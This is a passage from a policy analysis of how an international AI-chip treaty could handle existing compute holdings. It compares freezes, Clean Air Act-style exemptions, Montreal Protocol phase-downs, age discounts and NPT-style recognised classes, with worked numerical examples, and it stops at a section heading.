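Under a freeze, each party keeps what it already has, so negotiators don't have to argue over what share each one deserves. That makes a freeze quicker to agree on than a formula based on population or need, although SALT I still took two and a half years to negotiate. The drawback is that a freeze locks in the existing ratio between the parties' holdings for as long as it lasts.

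In 1972 the United States could accept fewer launchers because it was ahead in other ways. Party B has no obvious advantage to make up for holding a fifth as much as Party A. The actual gap between the United States and China is wider, so China could object as the Soviet Union did in 1964. Countries with hardly any chips would have even more reason to object.

China might still do worse by waiting, since a later freeze would lock in an even more unequal ratio if American companies kept adding chips faster than Chinese companies did. The Chinese government would have to weigh this against its hopes of using chips from Huawei and other Chinese companies to catch up. If it expected to close the gap within a few years, refusing the freeze would make sense.

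A time limit would probably make the offer easier to accept. SALT I was supposed to last five years, and its terms were not to prejudice a later agreement. A chip freeze could include the same provisions, so that B would not be accepting a fifth of A's capacity forever. But B should not rely too heavily on the end date, because the freeze might continue past it. When SALT I expired in October 1977 with no successor ready, both governments announced they would keep observing it.

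## Exempting existing holdings, as the Clean Air Act and emissions trading did

A treaty could exempt existing chips from the cap instead of freezing them. The United States did something similar in the 1970s, when it set strict national air pollution standards for new power plants and mostly exempted old ones. Legislators expected the old plants to close within a few decades, but many ran for far longer.

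### What Congress required of new and old plants

Burning coal gives off sulphur dioxide, which harms the lungs and causes acid rain. Under the Clean Air Act of 1970, large boilers built after 1971 could emit no more than 1.2 pounds of it per million British thermal units of heat. In 1977 Congress added a permit system called New Source Review, and large new power-plant boilers also had to remove up to 90% of the sulphur dioxide their fuel would otherwise have produced. In practice this required a scrubber, which cleans the exhaust gas. According to *Still your grandfather's boiler* (Bialek, Gregory and colleagues, 2022), a scrubber for a 100-megawatt boiler cost $25 million to $150 million, plus $0.8 million to $2 million a year to run.

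These standards did not apply to existing boilers unless their owners substantially modified them. Old plants still faced some regulation, because each state had to write a plan for meeting national air quality standards and could order a plant to clean up or close. Oren (2016) argues in *Struggling for Context* that Congress expected the state plans to deal with old plants, and that it meant the national standards for new plants to stop states with clean air from luring industry away with looser rules.

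Lawmakers also thought a power plant had an economic life of about 30 years. Senator Howard Baker told a hearing that most of the 200 coal plants then over 20 years old would close within 5 to 20 years. But Bialek and colleagues report that over 40% of the coal boilers in use in 1977 were still operating in 2018.

### How much longer old plants ran

Richard Revesz and Jack Lienke, who wrote a history of the exemption, blame it for much of this delay. In *The Tragic Flaw of the Clean Air Act* (The Regulatory Review, 2016), they report that by 2012 more than three quarters of American coal capacity was over 30 years old and nearly a fifth was over 50.

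The plants' ages alone don't prove that the exemption kept them open. Oren points out that in 1970 oil was cheap and utilities were planning nuclear plants, so coal seemed likely to be phased out. The oil embargo of 1973 and the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 changed that outlook. Old coal plants would probably have outlived expectations even if Congress had treated them like new ones.

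In theory, owners replace an old plant when the savings on fuel and repairs exceed the price of a new one, so a rule that makes only new plants more expensive leads them to wait longer. In the model in *The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation* (Stavins, 2005), owners keep a machine until its rising maintenance costs equal what it earns. When new machines become more expensive, old ones earn more, so owners retire them later.

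Maloney and Brady tested this in 1988 by comparing investment and pollution across states and over time. *Political Limits of the Market for "BAT Medallions"* (Brady, Maloney and Abbott, 1990) reports that they found regulation had raised the average age of industrial capital by 25% in the most strictly regulated states. In 1980, emission rates in those states were 27% higher than in less strict ones. But those states had strict rules because their air was dirty, so old, dirty plants may have partly caused the regulation.

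Nelson, Tietenberg and Donihue (1993) studied 44 privately owned utilities from 1969 to 1983. They estimated that regulation made the utilities' equipment 3.29 years older on average, an increase of 24.6%, but found no significant effect of the extra age on emissions. Without regulation, utilities would have replaced equipment sooner, but emissions per unit of electricity would have been about 35% higher. Stavins suggests that age may have made little difference because new coal plants stopped becoming more fuel-efficient in the 1970s.

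The best evidence comes from individual boilers. *Still Your Grandfather's Boiler* compared exempt boilers with those subject to the 1977 rules, allowing for differences in the boilers and in state regulations. The published version (Bialek-Gregory, Gregory and colleagues, 2025) found that the exemption cut a boiler's chance of retiring in a given year by 2.4 percentage points, or 60%, which implies a fall from about 4% to 1.6%. If those rates stayed constant, 85% of exempt boilers would survive another ten years, compared with 66% of the others.

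Exempt boilers also ran about 1,150 more hours a year, or 13% of the year. Scrubbers are expensive to run, so a utility with both exempt and non-exempt plants could save money by running the exempt ones more. Bialek-Gregory and colleagues put the damage from the extra sulphur dioxide at up to $2.5 billion a year.

An exemption does less lasting damage when the exempt equipment wears out sooner, as cars do. According to Stavins, Gruenspecht estimated in 1982 that strict emission standards for new cars had cut sales by 2% to 5% over five years, because people kept their old cars. Carbon monoxide emissions were about 1% higher over the first four years than they would have been without the standards, but 4.5% lower by 1990.

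### What counts as a modification

Owners who modified an old plant could lose its exemption, and they have fought the government over the meaning of "modification" for decades. The Clean Air Act defines a modification as "any physical change" to a plant, or change in how it operates, that increases its emissions. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has long excluded routine maintenance, repair and replacement. It traditionally decided what was routine case by case, considering the nature, extent, purpose, frequency and cost of the work.

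In the 1980s a Wisconsin utility planned to renovate its ageing Port Washington power station. The EPA decided in a memo by Clay (1988), *Applicability of Prevention of Significant Deterioration (PSD) and New Source Performance Standards*, that this was not routine work. The utility sued, and in *Wisconsin Elec. Power Co. v. Reilly* (1990) the Seventh Circuit agreed with the EPA that the $70.5 million project was a modification. But the court rejected part of the EPA's calculation of the increase in emissions, which was based on the plant's potential emissions.

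In 2003 the EPA tried to replace case-by-case judgment with a cost threshold. Owners could replace parts with equivalent ones without a permit, even if emissions rose, as long as the cost was no more than 20% of the unit's replacement value. In *New York v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006), the D.C. Circuit struck down the rule because Congress had written "any physical change", which includes replacing parts. The Department of Justice asked the Supreme Court to take the case, but the Court declined.

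The argument continued in July 2026, when the same appeals court upheld a rule from the first Trump administration. The rule lets owners count a project's emission cuts as well as its increases at the first stage of review (Liskow & Lewis, *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA's NSR "Project Emissions Accounting" Rule*, 2026). Industry had complained that the earlier approach discouraged upgrades, while environmentalists called the new one a loophole (Guillén, *DC Circuit upholds Pruitt-era EPA air permitting policy*, 2026). The court left room for later challenges to individual cases.

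Industry's complaint has some merit. Stavins points out that owners may put off useful repairs and efficiency improvements for fear of losing the exemption. The rule can therefore keep an old plant open and in poor condition.

Federal regulations set a clearer test for rebuilt plants in eCFR's *§ 60.15 Reconstruction*. If new parts cost more than 50% of a comparable new facility, the plant counts as new even if its emissions don't rise, as long as it can feasibly meet the standards. Owners must give 60 days' notice before starting, and the EPA then has 30 days to decide. For certain chemical plants, eCFR's *§ 60.488 Reconstruction* leaves small parts such as nuts, bolts and pump seals out of the cost calculation. It also adds together the costs of replacement programmes begun within two years, which makes it harder to split one large project into several small ones.

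### Free permits based on past pollution

In pollution control, grandfathering can also mean giving existing polluters free permits under cap and trade. In this system, a government limits total emissions, issues a matching number of permits and lets polluters trade them. It can auction the permits instead of giving them away. Plants that get free permits still need one for every ton they emit, so they are not exempt, but they start with an asset that newcomers may have to buy.

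The United States adopted this system for sulphur dioxide in 1990. It gave each existing plant free permits according to this formula, then adjusted the total to fit the national cap:

free permits = average yearly fuel use in 1985–87 × a standard emission rate

Owners kept receiving free permits after closing a plant and could sell all of them, so they had no reason to keep the plant running just to hold on to the permits. Bialek and colleagues conclude that the free permits probably had no effect on when owners retired their boilers.

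The European Union started a similar scheme for carbon dioxide in 2005. In most member states, a plant that closed lost its free permits, which gave owners a reason to keep old plants open. Governments also set aside free permits for new plants, which helped newcomers enter the market but rewarded them for building polluting plants.

European governments gave away at least 95% of the emissions permits for 2005 to 2007. They had poor data on past emissions and relied partly on companies' own forecasts, which companies had an incentive to exaggerate. In spring 2006, the first verified figures showed that emissions were below the number of permits. The price roughly halved within weeks and was close to zero by the end of 2007, because companies could not carry these permits into the next period. Checking the baseline before giving out permits would have prevented much of this.

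Power companies made billions of euros in windfall profits from free permits, even while the price was high. Suppose a permit to emit a tonne of carbon dioxide sells for €20, and a coal plant emits 0.9 tonnes per megawatt-hour. Each megawatt-hour uses up permits that the company could have sold for €18, so the company will ask €18 more for its electricity. If coal plants set the market price, customers pay the extra €18 even though the company got its permits free. Since 2013 the EU has made most power companies buy their permits at auction, while many manufacturers still get some free.

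### The case for exempting existing holders

Supporters of exemptions argue first that they make it possible to pass laws. Established companies may accept strict rules for newcomers because those rules protect them from competition, and legislators don't have to impose visible costs on existing plants. In 1970 the chairmen of the relevant House and Senate committees both came from West Virginia, a coal state, and Oren doubts that they would have accepted national limits on existing coal plants.

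Revesz and Lienke reply that Congress did regulate existing polluters in the Clean Water Act of 1972. The law gave them five years to meet a fairly lax standard and six more to meet one almost as strict as the standard for new polluters. They also argue that exempt companies keep lobbying to protect their advantage. In September 2026, for example, the EPA repealed most of a 2024 rule that included greenhouse gas limits for existing coal plants. EPA (2026) objected that the 2024 requirements would have made many power plants retire early, though the repeal also removed limits on some new gas plants.

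Oren answers that the water law was a special case, because a federal permit programme already covered existing polluters. He adds that a legal duty may achieve little if the industry is powerful. Congress ordered standards for power plants' cooling-water intakes in 1972, and the EPA did not set them until 2004.

The political argument for exempting existing holdings is stronger for a chip treaty than it was for the Clean Air Act, because Party A can refuse to sign, whereas a utility in Ohio could not opt out of American law. Party A probably won't sign without some favourable treatment of its existing chips, but that treatment need not be permanent.

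A second argument is that owners invested in good faith under the old law. But laws often change, and governments don't usually compensate investors when demand falls or a competitor invents something better. Revesz and Lienke warn that protecting investors from new rules could encourage them to invest too much in harmful activities beforehand. Stockpiling chips before a treaty would be an example. The argument is reasonable for chips bought before anyone discussed a limit, but weak for chips bought after negotiators announced a cutoff date.

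The third argument is that adding a scrubber to an old plant can cost more than designing a new plant around one, so it may be efficient to treat old and new plants differently. The advantage of doing so shrinks as the old plant's repair bills grow, which supports a temporary exemption but not an indefinite one.

For chips, the equivalent cost is the value of the work that a chip could still have done if it hadn't been switched off. The purchase price doesn't count, because it is already spent either way. A treaty that made a company switch off a new $30,000 chip would destroy a lot of value, but the loss would be much smaller for a chip near the end of its useful life.

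### What an exemption would do to chips

An exempt chip would become more valuable because it could do work that a new chip could do only with an allowance. Suppose a permanent unit of allowance costs $15,000, as in the earlier figures. At 10% interest, that adds $1,500 a year to the cost of using a new H100. If new chips set the price of computing, an exempt H100 can earn $1,500 a year more.

Suppose the H100's work is worth $3,000 a year without a treaty. Running and repairing it costs $1,000 in the first year and $500 more each year after that, so the cost in year *n* is 500 × (*n* + 1). The owner keeps the chip as long as it earns at least as much as it costs:

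| Rule | What the owner gains by keeping the chip running | Last year it is worth running |
|---|---|---|
| No treaty | $3,000 a year | 5 |
| Existing chips are exempt, and the exemption ends when the chip retires | $4,500 a year | 8 |
| Owner gets a free permanent allowance and may sell it when the chip retires | $3,000 a year | 5 |

In the last row the chip also earns $4,500, but retiring it frees an allowance worth $1,500 a year, so keeping it gains the owner only $3,000. Exempting old boilers differs from giving their owners sulphur dioxide permits in the same way. The figures are invented and don't address how long chips can physically last.

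A cap could fail if exempt chips last longer than negotiators expect. Suppose they expect Party A's exempt chips, totaling 10 million H100-equivalents, to retire at 2 million a year, and let A add 2 million of new chips each year to keep the total at 10 million. If the old chips all last three years longer than expected, none retire in the first three years, and A's total rises to 16 million, 60% more than planned. The total would return to 10 million only after eight years.

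Delaying new power plants meant more pollution because they were usually cleaner than old ones, but slow replacement of chips would not by itself defeat a treaty's purpose, since new chips are more capable. The danger comes from counting new and old chips separately, which a treaty could avoid by putting all chips under one cap and giving existing holders a free allowance. If that allowance never expired, however, it would amount to a freeze with a replacement right, and A would keep its lead. An exemption that lasts only as long as the chip would eventually end that lead, even if late.

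Owners of exempt chips would also use them for whatever the treaty restricted on new ones, much as utilities ran their old boilers for more hours. If inspectors monitored training only on new chips, developers would move their most sensitive training to old ones. Chips exempt from the cap should therefore still be subject to inspection and to limits on training.

### When an upgraded server stops being an existing one

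Owners would try to improve exempt servers piece by piece. A cost test like the EPA's 50% rule would work badly because the AI chips make up most of a server's price. Suppose a new server with eight H100s costs $300,000, including $240,000 for the chips. The owner could replace everything except the chips for $60,000, or 20% of the total, and the server would still count as existing.

A treaty could instead look at what the hardware can do. A server would lose its exemption if either of these were true:

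1. **It contains a newly packaged AI chip.** Any chip packaged after the cutoff date would count as new, even if it replaced a broken one of the same model. Otherwise owners could renew an exempt server forever. They could still use spare chips listed in the baseline declaration.
2. **Its hardware is more than 10% faster than on the cutoff date.** Inspectors would check the rated speed of its calculations, the speed at which its chips read their memory, and the speed of its network links per chip. A rise of more than 10% in any of the three would be enough.

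Inspectors would add up all changes since the cutoff date, because under a two-year window like the one for chemical plants, an owner could wait until earlier changes no longer counted and then make more.

The owner of an exempt eight-H100 server might replace its memory and network. "Memory" could mean the server's ordinary memory modules, which a technician can swap in minutes, or the high-bandwidth memory, which is sealed into the same package as each processor.

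| Work on the server | Change in rated speed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary memory replaced with the same kind, and network cards with cards of the same speed | None | Existing |
| Ordinary memory doubled, network unchanged | None in the three ratings | Existing |
| Ordinary memory doubled, and network links raised from 200 to 400 gigabits per second per chip | Network +100% | New |
| Processors repackaged with faster high-bandwidth memory | Memory +43% | New under both parts of the test |

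The third case is the most likely. The server's eight chips would now count towards the cap, and allowances for them would cost $120,000, at $15,000 per chip, so most owners would probably keep the slower network. This seems acceptable, because faster links mainly help with training.

The last case would require a packaging plant and might never make commercial sense, but the gain is realistic. Nvidia's H200 is essentially an H100 with more memory, which it reads about 43% faster. It still counts as one H100-equivalent because its rated computing speed is the same.

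This test should discourage fewer useful repairs than New Source Review did. Owners could install better cooling, more efficient power supplies or monitoring devices without risking the exemption, because none of these would raise any of the three ratings. They could also make the server more productive with better software, which inspectors have no practical way to stop. Owners could describe planned work in advance and get a decision within 30 days, as under the EPA's reconstruction rule.

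The result also depends on the unit against which a change is measured. When the EPA assessed the Port Washington renovation under its performance standards, it compared the spending with the value of the boilers rather than the whole power station, leaving out equipment such as the turbines. For chips, the server is a sensible unit, since the register already matches each chip to a server. If inspectors averaged over a data centre with 1,000 servers, the owner could double the network speed of 99 of them and stay under the 10% limit.

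An owner could connect two exempt clusters and train a larger model on the combined chips without changing any server's rating. The treaty should require owners to give notice of changes like this and let inspectors apply the training limits to the combined cluster.

Owners may also ask to offset upgrades by retiring other chips, as American power companies can now count emission cuts against increases within a project. Suppose an owner scraps one exempt server and fits new chips of equal capacity in another. Total capacity stays the same, but the exempt stock no longer shrinks as its chips wear out. If negotiators want the exemption to end eventually, they should refuse such offsets and make the owner use allowance for the new chips.

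## Phasing down or discounting older chips

An exemption lets owners run old chips for as long as they want, whereas a phase-down lowers the permitted amount on fixed dates. Counting old chips at a discount can make a low limit easier to accept. The best-known phase-down is the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer. It also provides otherwise missing evidence on stockpiling, because some companies could earn a larger allowance by producing more in its baseline years.

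### The Montreal Protocol's steps

Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, foams and spray cans until scientists found that these gases destroy ozone. The original treaty text, in UNEP's *Article 2* (UNEP is the UN Environment Programme), limited each country's yearly production and consumption to a percentage of its 1986 level. Governments adopted the treaty on 16 September 1987, so by then it was too late to raise a baseline by producing more. They later made the cuts much faster, as UNEP's *Article 2A* shows:

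| From | Limit in the 1987 text, as a share of 1986 | Limit after later changes |
|---|---|---|
| July 1989 | 100% | 100% |
| July 1993 | 80% | 100% |
| January 1994 | 80% | 25% |
| January 1996 | 80% | 0, with some exceptions |
| July 1998 | 50% | 0, with some exceptions |

The Montreal Protocol made it fairly easy to tighten its limits. Two thirds of the parties voting could deepen the cuts for everyone, as long as they accounted for at least half of total consumption. Companies also helped by developing substitutes for CFCs faster than expected. Chip owners have no substitute ready, so a chip treaty should not count on its parties speeding up the schedule.

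The protocol limited how much gas a country produced and used each year, without requiring anyone to scrap a working refrigerator. A cap on chips limits the stock, so lowering the cap can force owners to switch off chips that still work.

Negotiators also had to deal with unfinished factories. A country could add a new factory's output to its 1986 baseline if it met four conditions:

- The country had begun building the factory, or signed the contract, before 16 September 1987.
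- National legislation had provided for it before 1 January 1987.
- The country finished it by the end of 1990.
- The extra output did not raise consumption above 0.5 kilograms per person.

This suited the Soviet Union, whose five-year plan ran from 1986 to 1990. A chip treaty could apply a similar test to data centres under construction. The requirement that approval predate the talks is the most useful part, since a buyer can sign a contract overnight.

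Developing countries that used little of these gases could delay the cuts by ten years and got later baselines. For CFCs, UNEP's *Article 5* set the consumption baseline at the country's 1995–97 average or 0.3 kilograms per person, whichever was lower. Later baselines cover two families of replacement gases. Hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) damage the ozone layer less than CFCs do, and hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) barely damage it but warm the climate.

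| Gases | Baseline for developing countries | Freeze | First 10% cut | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCFCs | 2009–10 average | 2013 | 2015 | 0 in 2030, with a small allowance |
| HFCs, main group | 2020–22 average, plus 65% of the HCFC baseline | 2024 | 2029 | 20% in 2045 |
| HFCs, later group | 2024–26 average, plus 65% of the HCFC baseline | 2028 | 2032 | 15% in 2047 |

The small allowance averages 2.5% of the baseline a year until 2040, mostly for servicing refrigerators and air conditioners that already exist in 2030. A chip treaty that phased out old servers might need a similar allowance for spare parts.

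Governments chose these baselines early enough to give producers years to plan for them. They agreed on the one for HCFCs on 22 September 2007, according to *Landmark Agreement To Strengthen Montreal Protocol Provides Powerful Climate Mitigation*, and on those for HFCs in October 2016.

### What Chinese refrigerant makers did in 2020–22

China is the world's largest producer of HFCs. Its environment ministry's draft quota plan, 生态环境部's *2024 年度氢氟碳化物配额总量设定与分配实施方案（征求意见稿）*, gave each company a production quota for each gas equal to its average verified output in the three baseline years:

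quota = (output in 2020 + output in 2021 + output in 2022) / 3

Companies had expected something like this and competed for quota by producing at a loss. By early 2023 one common refrigerant, R32, was selling for 12,000 to 14,000 yuan a tonne and cost about 18,000 to make, according to the Chinese financial newspaper 证券时报. To gain one tonne of yearly quota, a company had to make an extra tonne in each of the three years, which at those prices meant losing 12,000 to 18,000 yuan.

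Juhua, one of the largest producers, sold 46% more HFCs in 2020 than in 2019, although its prices fell by 32%. Its profits dropped from 899 million yuan to 95 million.

The companies stopped selling at a loss when it no longer helped them gain quota. A representative of another producer, Sanmei, told the newspaper that there was no reason to sell at a loss because sales in 2023 would no longer affect the quota. A third company, Yonghe, had already shut down its R32 production because it thought it had done enough to secure its quota. This supports the idea that people will not stockpile to raise a baseline if late purchases don't count toward it.

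The ministry came to the same view after talking to the industry. Its explanatory note, 生态环境部's *《2024 年度氢氟碳化物配额总量设定与分配实施方案（征求意见稿）》编制说明*, acknowledges that producers had kept supplies plentiful to raise their quotas. Neither source estimates how many extra tonnes the producers made. Weak demand during the pandemic may explain some of the low prices, and air-conditioner makers were switching from HCFCs to HFCs anyway.

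China ended up with a loose limit. In 2023 it used HFCs equivalent to 769 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, or 85% of its baseline, according to the campaign group EIA UK's *China's emissions of climate-harming refrigerants*. Consumption could rise by about a sixth before reaching the freeze level. Some of that room comes from the added 65% of the HCFC baseline. The ministry held back part of that addition in 2024 because it feared even more oversupply.

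A baseline averaged over future years would be easier to inflate for chips than it was for gas. A tonne of R32 counts only in the year a company makes it, but a chip bought in the first of three baseline years would count in all three.

### Old chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention requires its members to destroy their chemical weapons, but it has easier rules for old ones. OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* describes two categories:

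| Date of manufacture | Further condition | What the owner must do |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1925 | None | Dispose of them as toxic waste under national law |
| 1925 to 1946 | Too deteriorated to use as chemical weapons | Destroy them like other chemical weapons, though the OPCW's Executive Council may change the deadline and order |

States must still report old chemical weapons. A state has 30 days after joining to submit what it knows about them, or 180 days after discovery if it finds them later, according to FAS's *Part IV(B). Old Chemical Weapons and Abandoned Chemical Weapons*. Inspectors then check whether the weapons qualify as old.

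The date has been much easier to apply than the condition. The convention took effect in 1997, but its members have still not agreed on guidelines for deciding when a weapon from 1925 to 1946 is too deteriorated to use.

Chips would have a similar problem. A serial number and the packaging plant's records can establish a chip's age, but the owner could use software to make a working chip fail a test. A treaty should therefore base easier terms on the date of manufacture, and count a chip as unusable only after its destruction has been certified.

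### How fast AI chips lose value

Companies spread the cost of a server over the number of years they expect to use it, and those estimates have mostly grown. Microsoft went from four years to six in 2022 and Alphabet did the same in 2023, according to DSHR's Blog (2025). Amazon and Oracle moved from five to six in 2024, and Meta from five to five and a half in January 2025. Amazon returned to five years for some servers in 2025. It cited the faster pace of AI development, according to *GPU Useful Life*, which draws on company filings.

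Critics think even five years is too long. The investor Michael Burry argues for two to three years, which he says would cut the big cloud companies' reported earnings by more than $176 billion from 2026 to 2028. According to the National Law Review, Nvidia replied that customers choose four to six years because they use the chips for that long. In Fortune (2026), the investment manager Chris Brightman also argued that AI hardware stops covering its full cost well before five or six years. None of these parties is neutral. Longer lives make cloud companies look more profitable, Nvidia wants to sell chips, and Burry bets on share prices falling.

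Brightman's test includes the purchase price, which no longer matters when an owner decides whether to switch a chip off.

Chips can physically last much longer than they remain economically useful. *How long can Big Tech's AI bet really last?* (2025) quotes the researcher Timothy DeStefano's estimate that chips last 5 to 10 years physically but only 3 to 5 years economically. The computer scientist David Bader expects a chip to be useful for training models for 18 to 24 months, then for running finished models for another five years. Nvidia's finance chief says chips the company shipped six years ago are still fully in use.

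There is little public data on chip failures. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s in 2024, faults in the chips or their memory interrupted the work about 200 times in 54 days, a rate of roughly 8 faults per 100 chips a year. The share of chips that failed permanently was probably lower, since a restart can clear many faults.

Resale prices fall quickly. According to Standard Mobile Company's *The Rise of Refurbished GPUs* (2026), Nvidia's A100, the model before the H100, cost $10,000 to $15,000 new in 2023 and $2,800 to $4,500 used in April 2026. That is a fall of about 70% in three years, though the figures come from a company in the resale business. Trading is also becoming more organised. SiliconANGLE's *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs* (2026) reports that a dedicated market for these chips opened in July 2026.

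Chip rents do not always fall with age. The H100 was four years old in September 2026, when its rent rose 22% in a month to $3.28 an hour, according to one trading platform's data reported in 정's *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (2026). Buyers who could not get newer chips were turning to old ones. By late November the rent was nearly 60% higher than a year earlier, according to 星島日報's *英偉達股價腰斬 舊款芯片租金反升六成* (2026), which also mentions tight credit as a possible cause. But the shortage may be easing. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus in recent weeks.

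Nvidia's published ratings, for the chip alone at 16 bits, show how much efficiency has improved between generations:

| Chip | Trillion operations per second | Maximum power (watts) | Trillion operations per second per watt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | 312 | 400 | 0.78 |
| H100 (2022) | 990 | 700 | 1.41 |
| B200 (2024) | about 2,250 | 1,000 | 2.25 |

Energy efficiency rose by about 80% from the A100 to the H100 and 60% from the H100 to the B200. This gives owners who are short of power a strong reason to replace old chips. The reason is much weaker when power is available, because electricity costs a small fraction of what a chip earns. At 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, the electricity for an H100, including its share of server and cooling power, costs about 11 cents an hour, and in September the chip rented for thirty times that.

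### Three ways to discount a chip

A discount by **performance** counts each chip by how much computing it can do. An A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second and an H100 performs 990 trillion, so an A100 counts as 312 / 990 ≈ 0.315 of an H100, and one million A100s count as about 315,000 H100-equivalents. This discount only converts units, and a cap set in H100-equivalents applies it automatically. The Montreal Protocol similarly counts a tonne of CFC-115 as 0.6 tonnes because it does about 60% as much damage to the ozone layer as a tonne of CFC-11.

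A discount by **energy efficiency** counts a chip for less if it needs more electricity for the same work. The A100 does about 55% as much work per watt as the H100 (0.78 / 1.41), so a million A100s would count as 315,000 × 0.55 ≈ 174,000. Rents are thirty times the cost of electricity, so owners probably won't use inefficient chips less. This weakens the argument for the discount, which assumes that they will. If the rule also counted efficient chips for more, it would reward owners for wasting power. A cap in megawatts would have the opposite effect, because an A100 uses about 1.8 times as much power as an H100 for the same work.

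A discount by **age** takes off a percentage once a chip reaches a certain age. With 50% off, the million A100s count as

1,000,000 × 0.315 × (1 − 0.5) = 157,500

| How the treaty counts one million A100s | H100-equivalents counted | Real capacity left uncounted |
|---|---|---|
| Performance only | 315,000 | 0 |
| Performance and energy efficiency | 174,000 | 141,000 |
| Performance and 50% off for age | 157,500 | 157,500 |

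Prices are too unstable for negotiators to base the discount on market value instead. Two measures of the H100's rental price in mid-October 2026 were $2.74 and $3.53 an hour, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). A discount based on rental prices would also have shrunk over the past year, even though the chips got older.

Rents give an idea of how much the performance measure leaves out. In September the H200 rented for $4.56 an hour, 39% more than the H100, presumably because of its better memory. If the parties want to count older chips for less because they have worse memory, they should measure the memory rather than use age as a stand-in.

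### Hidden capacity and a market for old chips

The 50% discount doesn't change how much work the A100s in the example can do. A party that replaced 157,500 H100s with a million A100s would declare the same total, but its real capacity would grow by 157,500 H100-equivalents.

At first this might not matter much. At recent growth rates, chips more than three years old make up only about 6% of all the computing capacity ever sold, so halving their weight would hide about 3%. But a cap slows the purchase of new chips, and the stock gets older. Suppose Party A has a cap of 10 million, replaces its chips steadily and keeps each for five years. Two fifths of its chips are then more than three years old. If those count at half, each unit of real capacity counts on average as

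0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8

Party A could therefore hold 10 / 0.8 = 12.5 million H100-equivalents under a 10 million cap. The extra 2.5 million is more than Party B's entire stock. Party A would also have a reason to keep its chips longer than five years, which would leave even more of its capacity uncounted.

The discount would also raise the price of old chips. If one unit of allowance costs $15,000, an A100 counted by performance uses $4,725 worth of allowance, or about $2,360 worth with a 50% discount for age. A buyer who is short of allowance could therefore pay up to $2,360 above the used price of $2,800 to $4,500 for an A100 that qualified. Dealers would look for old chips in countries outside the treaty, and chips that owners would otherwise have scrapped would be used again.

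Negotiators could limit the damage by fixing the qualifying date, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does. If the discount applied only to chips packaged before 2022, for example, the qualifying stock could only shrink. They could also restrict the discount to chips on a party's own baseline declaration and end it when the owner sells the chip.

Openly giving the party more allowance would be simpler. A party with a million A100s could count them at their full 315,000 and receive 157,500 extra units. This would let it keep the same chips as a discount would, but it would gain nothing by hoarding A100s. Rivals would also see the concession in the headline figure, which may be why some negotiators would prefer a discount.

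### When a phase-down is almost free

A phase-down costs existing owners little if chips wear out at least as fast as the limit falls. They give up the chance to replace those chips, but nobody has to switch off one that works. Party A's 10 million chips show how this depends on the schedule and on how long chips last:

| Limit falls each year by | First year if A loses 20% of its chips | First year if A loses 10% of its chips |
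|---|---|---|
| 10% of the baseline | A may add 1 million | No change needed |
| 20% of the baseline | No change needed | A must switch off 1 million |
| 30% of the baseline | A must switch off 1 million | A must switch off 2 million |

DeStefano's range of 5 to 10 years means losing 20% to 10% of the original stock each year. A treaty should be based on the slower rate, because a cap removes one of the main reasons to retire chips early. Today an owner who is short of power may scrap working chips to make room for better ones. Under a cap, an owner who has used up its allowance can't add computing capacity by replacing old chips, so it may as well run them until they break. Old power plants also ran longer when only new ones faced strict rules.

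Switching off working chips would be very expensive in a shortage. An H100 rented around the clock at September's price brings in about $28,700 a year before costs, so turning off a million of them would give up nearly $29 billion a year in revenue. If rents fell to a tenth of that price, turning them off would be much easier to accept.

Real stocks also do not wear out evenly, because most AI chips are new. If sales grew 2.5-fold a year until the cutoff date and every chip lasted exactly five years, only about 15% of the stock would retire in the first three years, followed by about 24% in the fourth year and 61% in the fifth. Equal yearly cuts of 20% would therefore force owners to switch off many nearly new chips at the beginning. The original Montreal timetable would suit chips better, since it began with a freeze and made its first cut four years later.

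## Recognising existing holders as a class, as the nuclear treaties did

Freezes, exemptions, phase-downs and discounts all determine how many existing chips a party may keep. A treaty could instead specify which parties may hold large numbers of chips, without limiting how many. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 did this for nuclear weapons by recognising five countries that already had them and barring every other member from having any.

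### Who counts as a nuclear-weapon state

Article IX(3) of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five countries had done so: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and, last, China, which first tested in October 1964. The treaty opened for signature eighteen months after the cutoff, so by then no government could qualify by rushing a test.

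The two classes have very different duties under the text, which the UN's disarmament office reproduces in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*:

| | Nuclear-weapon states | All other members |
|---|---|---|
| Holding weapons | The treaty does not forbid it | Forbidden |
| Number of weapons | No limit | Zero |
| Passing weapons on | Forbidden | Forbidden to receive them |
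| Inspections | None required | Required for all peaceful nuclear material |
| Amending the treaty | Each one has a veto | Only members on the IAEA's board have a veto |

The treaty set no limit on warhead numbers. By most estimates, the Soviet stockpile grew from roughly 9,000 warheads when the treaty opened for signature to about 40,000 in 1986.

The recognised states may also supply one another with material for weapons, though not with the weapons themselves. More than half of Britain's highly enriched uranium came from the United States, according to independent estimates cited in *Taking Stock of the Fissile Material Cut-off Treaty Process* (Podvig, 2024), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute.

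Recognising a status has different effects from recognising a quantity. Suppose a chip treaty recognised every party that held at least 1 million H100-equivalents on the cutoff date. Party A, with 10 million, and Party B, with 2 million, could buy as many more as they liked. Party C, with 100,000, would have to stay below 1 million for as long as the treaty lasted. A freeze, which recognises quantities, would limit each party to the number it already had.

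A status rule also changes the incentive to stockpile, which under a freeze applies to every extra chip. C would gain no status until it bought its 900,000th extra chip, which would make it a recognised holder permanently. At $30,000 each, the 900,000 chips would cost $27 billion, which a rich latecomer might well pay.

The NPT's drafters did not need a threshold, because a country either has exploded a bomb or hasn't, and other governments can usually detect the explosion from abroad. Owning chips is a matter of degree, so a chip treaty would need one. If negotiators moved the threshold to 3 million, B would drop out of the class, so B would fight over the threshold as hard as it would over a cap.

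### What the other states got in return

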